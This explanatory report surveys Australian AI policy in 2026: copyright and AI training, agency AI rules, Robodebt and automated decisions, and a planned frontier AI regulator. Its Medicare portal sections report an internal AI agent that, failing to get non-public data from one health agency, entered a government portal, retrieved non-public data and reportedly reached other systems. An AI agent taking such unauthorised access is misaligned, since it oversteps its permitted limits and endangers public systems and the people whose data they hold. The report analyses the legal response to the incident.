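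The Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) has not become law, and its commencement dates are blank. Submissions closed on 18 September, and the department says the bill is still subject to further consideration by government.

### Copyright and AI training

To train a language model, a developer usually copies books, articles and web pages onto its computers, often several times. Under the Copyright Act 1968, copying a substantial part of a protected work in Australia without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Australia has "fair dealing" exceptions for specific purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting, but no general fair use exception like that of the United States. Commercial training does not clearly fit any of the fair dealing exceptions, and no Australian court appears to have settled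 the question.

A text and data mining exception would have let developers copy works to analyse them by computer, including to train AI, without asking or paying the copyright owners. The Productivity Commission raised the idea in August 2025, as a new kind of fair dealing. The copying would still have had to be fair, so a developer could not have assumed the exception covered pirated books. Japan, Singapore and the European Union already had various exceptions for text and data mining. The European Union lets copyright owners opt out of its exception for commercial use.

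Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out the exception on 26 October 2025. She said the government had no plans to weaken copyright protection for the sake of AI, and that creators should be paid and keep control of their work. She left the remaining questions to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, which brings together creative industries, technology companies and other users of copyright material. When the Productivity Commission finished its report that December, it no longer pressed for an exception and instead recommended that the government monitor licensing, creators' incomes and overseas court cases for three years before deciding whether to change the law.

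Musicians, authors and publishers had campaigned hard against the exception. They argue that developers take their work to build products that compete with them, and that an exception would leave developers no reason to negotiate. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, estimated in 2024 that generative AI would put 23% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. This forecast comes from an interested party, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. A singer may also not want to license her voice for use in AI at any price, and Indigenous artists may be using stories or designs that belong to a community and that no individual has the authority to sell.

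Developers reply that they cannot realistically negotiate with millions of copyright owners, many of whom they could not find. They also say that strict rules will not stop companies from training models on Australian works, because companies can do so in countries with looser laws and sell the models in Australia. Australia would then lose the data centres and research jobs, they argue, and its creators would still not be paid. Scott Farquhar, who co-founded the software company Atlassian and chairs the Tech Council of Australia, said in July 2025 that fixing the problem could bring in billions of dollars in foreign investment.

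The developers are right that Australian copyright mainly restricts copying that happens in Australia. British copyright has the same limit, and in 2025 Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. But this limit also weakens the case for an exception. Companies also consider electricity, chips and skilled staff when choosing where to train, so it is hard to know how much training would move to Australia if only the copyright rule changed.

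The first of three matters the reference group is considering is whether to create a paid collective licensing scheme under the Copyright Act or leave licensing to voluntary deals. Under a collective scheme, a developer would pay one body, which would share the money among copyright owners, much as schools already pay to photocopy books. This would address the complaint that licensing requires millions of negotiations. However, creators would have less control over their work unless they could opt out, and the scheme would be hard to apply to models trained overseas unless Parliament made payment a condition of selling the model in Australia.

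The group is also considering a cheaper forum for enforcing small copyright claims, because a freelance illustrator who thinks a company has copied ten of her drawings could easily spend more on lawyers than she would win. She would still have trouble proving what was in the training data, because developers rarely publish it.

The group is also looking at who, if anyone, owns what AI produces. Australian copyright requires a human author. In 2010 the Full Federal Court held that Telstra had no copyright in its phone directories, largely because computers had done most of the compiling. A picture made from a one-line prompt probably has no owner for the same reason. An illustrator who spends two days reworking an AI draft may own her additions, but it is unclear how much work is enough.

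### The rules for federal agencies

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) wrote the Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, which covers the government's own use of AI. The first version took effect in September 2024, and version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. The policy binds federal departments and most agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Government bodies with a separate legal identity, such as the CSIRO, are only encouraged to follow it. The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

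Each agency must name an official accountable for carrying out the policy and publish a statement about how it uses AI, which it must review at least once a year. Version 2.0 added duties for individual uses. An agency must keep an internal register of its more significant uses, give each a responsible owner and assess its impact. Significant uses include those that could cause real harm, materially influence administrative decisions or deal directly with the public without human review. An agency must have senior officials oversee its high-risk uses and must report those uses to the DTA. Agencies had a year from December 2025 to set up their registers and have until 30 April 2027 to deal with uses that were already running.

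The policy is an instruction from the government to its own agencies. Parliament did not pass it, ministers can change it without a vote, and it has no penalties. An agency that ignores it may be contacted by the DTA, criticised in an audit or questioned at a Senate hearing. Federal finance law requires department heads to run their departments consistently with government policy, but that does not help members of the public much. Someone harmed by an agency's AI cannot sue over a skipped impact assessment alone and would have to find a breach of some other law.

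Early compliance with the policy was poor. In 2025 researchers at the ADM+S Centre looked for the transparency statements of 224 government bodies. They easily found 29. A deeper search brought the total to 101, but statements that are this hard to find do little for transparency. Some of the remaining bodies had no duty to publish one, so the compliance rate was probably higher than 101 in 224.

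DISR publishes a statement on its use of AI, which has improved. The department expanded it considerably in August 2026, according to *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* on APS AI Tracker, a website that records changes to agencies' statements. DISR says that it uses AI mostly for drafting, summarising and finding information, that the public does not deal with its AI systems directly, and that staff review the output before using it. It also says that staff do not treat AI output as a basis for decisions, but it lists "preparing draft advice or recommendations for human consideration" as a use. Both claims may be true, but a reader cannot tell which grants or programs those recommendations concern, or how often staff reject them. The internal register might show this, but the policy does not require DISR to publish it.

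In October 2026, the privacy regulator rewrote its statement on its own use of AI, having previously claimed not to use AI for any of its functions. The new version discloses several uses, including in case management, and names accountable officials, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. The regulator published it with "XXXXX" in place of the date of the last update.

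Agencies have a separate statutory duty under the Freedom of Information Act 1982 to publish information about how they make decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked how 23 agencies that are allowed to automate decisions disclosed this on their websites. The OAIC concluded in *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* that agencies need more guidance to meet their existing duties.

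### Robodebt and the planned framework for automated decisions

The case for stricter rules comes mainly from Robodebt, a scheme under which the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

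Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June. The program would divide A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assume that she had earned A$1,000 in each of them, including the 13 when she earned nothing. She would then appear to have been overpaid, and would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts this way.

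A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, under which agencies would tell people in plain language when they use automation, give them a clear way to seek review, and open the underlying rules to independent experts. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. The safeguards the department raised included testing and impact assessments before a system starts operating, monitoring while it runs, and notice, reasons and a route to human review for the people it affects. The Law Council of Australia, in *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)*, supports a right to request reasons and prefers review by a person inside the agency.

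Existing law does not deal well with automation. Many federal statutes let an agency use a computer to make decisions, each in its own wording. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt for a lump sum. The majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had made up their mind about waiving the interest. So the tax office could still pursue him for it.

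The framework is still a plan. In July 2026 ministers included it among their AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge. The Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities* promises only to "develop" it and gives no date or list of safeguards. Kate Chaney, the independent MP behind the chatbot provision in the Digital Duty of Care law, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that call for discretion. An independent's bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

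## Why the government added AI standards and a safety regulator in 2026

The framework for automated decisions is one of five consumer safety priorities that ministers announced in July 2026, all of which build on existing laws and institutions. A week earlier, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised new binding Australian Standards for AI and a new office in his own department to write them. At first the standards were mostly about data centres. Safety duties for frontier AI companies came in November, after the government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website.

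### The two announcements of July

Albanese announced the standards at the University of Sydney on 15 July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised clear rules for large data centres, strong copyright protection and legislation in early 2027. They said the standards would make safety and other requirements easier to verify, but listed no safety duties for model developers. According to Kuang, in *Australia is changing course on AI*, Albanese said the government would not try to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia could then miss out on investment.

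The Office of AI opened the same day in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office's job is to design and legislate the standards with other agencies and to help "unlock AI training in Australia". These aims could conflict, since strict conditions may deter the companies the office hopes to attract.

The consumer safety priorities came out the following week. The Attorney-General's Department lists a lead minister for each:

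| Priority | Lead minister | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Duty of Care | Communications | Passed, not yet in force |
| Second round of privacy reform | Attorney-General | Draft bill |
| AI safety at work | Employment and Workplace Relations | Under discussion in a forum of government, employers and unions |
| Surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury | Treasury portfolio examining options |
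| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Framework promised, no date |

IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the list amounted to a coherent plan. Most of the items were already under way, but the list made a minister accountable if any of them stalled.

DISR lost influence in July. It kept the AI Safety Institute, and its ministers signed the list, but it leads none of the five priorities. The Office of AI also took over much of the coordination that DISR had described as its own job, although PM&C says the two will work closely. The change may make coordination easier, because other departments are more likely to listen to the Prime Minister's department.

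### Data centres and AI training

On 26 August, National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders, backed the plan. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) expected the rules to cover hyperscale sites and large AI computing centres but not small facilities on a company's own premises. The government left the exact thresholds to consultation.

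Large data centres would have to pay for enough new generation to put at least as much energy into the grid as they draw, cover their own connection costs and cut their demand when the grid is under strain. They would also have to use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need.

National Cabinet also endorsed conditions "associated with delivering AI training", without explaining them. Mansour and colleagues thought these might extend the framework beyond physical infrastructure. In September the department published PM&C's consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026), which has a separate part on AI training. PM&C argued that training AI in Australia would benefit the country's security and safety. It also wanted developers to invest in local skills and research, and to support Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists.

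The safety argument is mostly about having the industry in Australia. A country that hosts the computers has more say over how companies use them and does not depend entirely on foreign infrastructure. But nearly all frontier developers train their models elsewhere, including the model involved in the Medicare case, and conditions on training in Australia do little about those models.

### The Medicare portal case

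Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its systems manage data on more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026). The portal in this case publishes statistics about the scheme. Documents that the government tabled in Parliament in November show how slowly the news travelled, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

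- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then enters the Medicare portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
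- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability is real.

OpenAI took 54 days to identify the incident and another 29 to report it. The Prime Minister's office and the government's own AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. A legal duty on AI companies to report quickly would shorten only part of this delay.

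OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the privacy effects "minor" but the incident serious. It also cites the Guardian's report that the agent had accessed three other systems. OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its slow response.

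In his July speech on AI safety, Charlton said researchers were discovering misbehaviour in tests "before they can be discovered in the wild". By then, the agent had been inside the portal, but nobody in the Australian government knew.

### Where existing law stopped short

Nearly five months after OpenAI breached a government portal, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to the Associated Press article *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

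The Criminal Code bans unauthorised access to restricted data, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Software is not a person, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to enter the portal. A company can be guilty if it authorised or permitted a crime, including through a culture that tolerated lawbreaking. But the Code generally bases a company's guilt on the conduct of an employee, officer or agent, and an AI agent is not an "agent" in that legal sense. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that some experts still wanted a prosecution. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's reporting.

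Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected when a data breach is likely to cause serious harm. This duty covers only personal information, so it probably never arose here. It also falls on the organisation that held the data. If the agent had copied patient files, Services Australia would have been responsible for reporting a breach it knew nothing about. OpenAI, which did know, might have had no duty under the scheme to tell anyone.

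Cyber incident law has a similar problem. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious attacks on their own systems, within 12 hours for the worst ones, and many businesses must report ransom payments. These rules are designed for attacks that the victim discovers first and the attacker won't disclose. In this case, the company behind the attacking software knew about the incident weeks before the victim did and was willing to report it eventually.

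Other laws were even less useful. Consumer law protects buyers, and OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone. Online safety law mostly protects people who use a service or see material on it.

### The review

On 24 September the government began a rapid review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, it would assess whether existing laws and arrangements were fit for purpose, including whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" could deter such incidents. The department worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose inbox had played a part in the response under review. The government separately told departments to urgently check the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI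 hack* (2026).

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny quotes three that deal directly with the legal gaps:

- **Reporting.** The government should consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
- **Protected disclosure.** It should explore protections for developers and others who report incidents or near misses. The model is the existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how the government can use what a company volunteers about a cyber incident.
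- **Criminal law.** Officials should consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, or both.

The proposed offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors might then not need to find an employee who intended the break-in. Australia already has a comparable offence for foreign bribery: a company can be liable for a bribe by someone acting for it unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

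All three recommendations are for officials to consider or explore options. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting duty and set no start date.

### The six obligations and the regulator

Albanese went further on the same day. He announced that the AI standards legislation would include a safety regulator and six obligations for frontier AI companies. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. Companies would have to:

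1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. notify the government quickly of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The regulator would be able to enforce "significant penalties", but the government has not said how large they would be. The obligations would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Government documents define frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge.

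The words "every stage of development" matter because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model that OpenAI had not released. A law that applied only to released models, or only to training in Australia, would not have covered it.

Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. OpenAI's 29-day wait after recording the incident probably would have, because that is hard to call quick notification. The 54 days before that are less clear. OpenAI could not report an incident it had not noticed, so whether that delay broke the rules would depend on how much monitoring the security obligation required. Speed matters because other attackers can use the same weakness. Burke said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a flaw and now take about 10 hours with AI, according to Stanciuc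 (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*.

### What remains undecided

No bill was before Parliament on 6 December, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027. The bill will need to define a frontier company. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to apply but would soon be outdated, while a definition based on "the cutting edge" would stay current but give companies little warning that they were about to be covered. The bill will also have to define what counts as operating in Australia. OpenAI has paying customers there and so has a reason to comply, but a foreign developer that only publishes model weights online may have no Australian office, contracts or revenue that the regulator could act against.

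It is also unclear which incidents companies would have to report. Models often misbehave in testing, and a duty to report every case would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. A duty that covered only actual harm would leave out the near misses that the review sought to include.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent testing, according to Stanciuc. A separate body would enforce the rules, which is a sensible division. But the institute currently tests models under agreements with developers, who may be less open if a bad result can lead to a fine. The bill could solve this by giving the institute a right of access, but ministers have not said whether it will. They have also not said whether the regulator would sit with the institute in DISR, with the Office of AI or on its own, or who would fund the extra testing.

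Another problem is that the new regulator's role could overlap with those of existing regulators. A company with a popular chatbot will have to submit risk assessments to eSafety under the Digital Duty of Care and would have to submit a safety framework to the new regulator. If the company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems and copied patient files, the hospital might have to notify the privacy regulator and the Australian Signals Directorate while the developer notified the AI regulator. Each agency could learn only part of what happened unless the bill provides for a single report or requires the agencies to share information.

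### Reversal or gap analysis

The law firm White & Case argued in July that the new policy "reverses" the government's earlier reliance on voluntary standards and existing law (*Australian AI Update*, 2026). Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* took much the same view. The November announcement further supports this view, because the government now plans an AI-specific law with its own regulator. The six obligations also resemble several of the guardrails the government dropped in 2025, including those on risk management, security and testing.

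The 2025 policy left room for new law, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in the National AI Plan that the government would "introduce targeted laws where needed". In his July speech, Charlton distinguished everyday harms, which he saw as familiar work for consumer and product regulators, from frontier risks, where he said governments would have to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence". The government has kept to that division. Existing regulators still oversee hiring tools, medical software and bank models, and only frontier developers would get the new safety duties. The Medicare review also resembled a gap analysis of a single incident.

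But gap analysis doesn't explain the July announcement. Albanese promised the standards two months before the government knew about the breach, and no published gap analysis preceded the standards. Many of the data centre rules are about power bills and water, which have little to do with whether the law covers harm caused by AI systems.

It explains the safety regulator better. Officials examined a real incident, and existing law does seem to put the reporting duties on the wrong organisation. But they found this gap because OpenAI sent an email, and looking for gaps in advance was meant to prevent that. Because the findings are secret, the public cannot tell whether officials considered a smaller fix, such as extending existing cyber reporting law to AI developers. That would have dealt with the late notification, but not with testing or security before an incident. On balance, the government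 has kept the 2025 policy for ordinary uses of AI and abandoned it for frontier developers.

### Reactions

The Greens and the Coalition both criticised the Office of AI in July, for opposite reasons. Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that it had no statutory powers and dismissed it as "a single door in his office", according to Kuang. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor said it would create "more bureaucracy" and slow the adoption of AI. The planned regulator would have the kind of powers Shoebridge said the office lacked, but it would also add to the bureaucracy Taylor opposes. The government has no Senate majority, so it will need votes from the Greens, the Coalition or enough of the crossbench to pass the standards.

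AI companies have been cooperative in public. Anthropic said in July that it respected the announcement and would take its responsibility to meet the requirements "seriously". It had earlier lobbied for clarity on copyright in connection with a possible A$21.6 billion investment. In November OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Large developers may prefer one national regulator to a series of improvised responses, and they lose little by welcoming obligations whose details they still hope to influence.

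Calls for regulation from outside the companies grew quickly after the breach, and The Nightly's *'Science fiction': Experts warn AI regulation 'urgent'* (2026) reported them on 24 September. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Guardian that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence the review suggested would apply to companies, so it might not satisfy him.

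Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, according to So. She wants to attract AI training to the country and sees copyright licensing as the main barrier. Hosting training would give the government more leverage over developers, but the regulator can be useful without it because Australia can still set conditions for companies that want to sell there, as it does for foreign makers of cars and medical devices. Those conditions will work best on companies that value their Australian customers.
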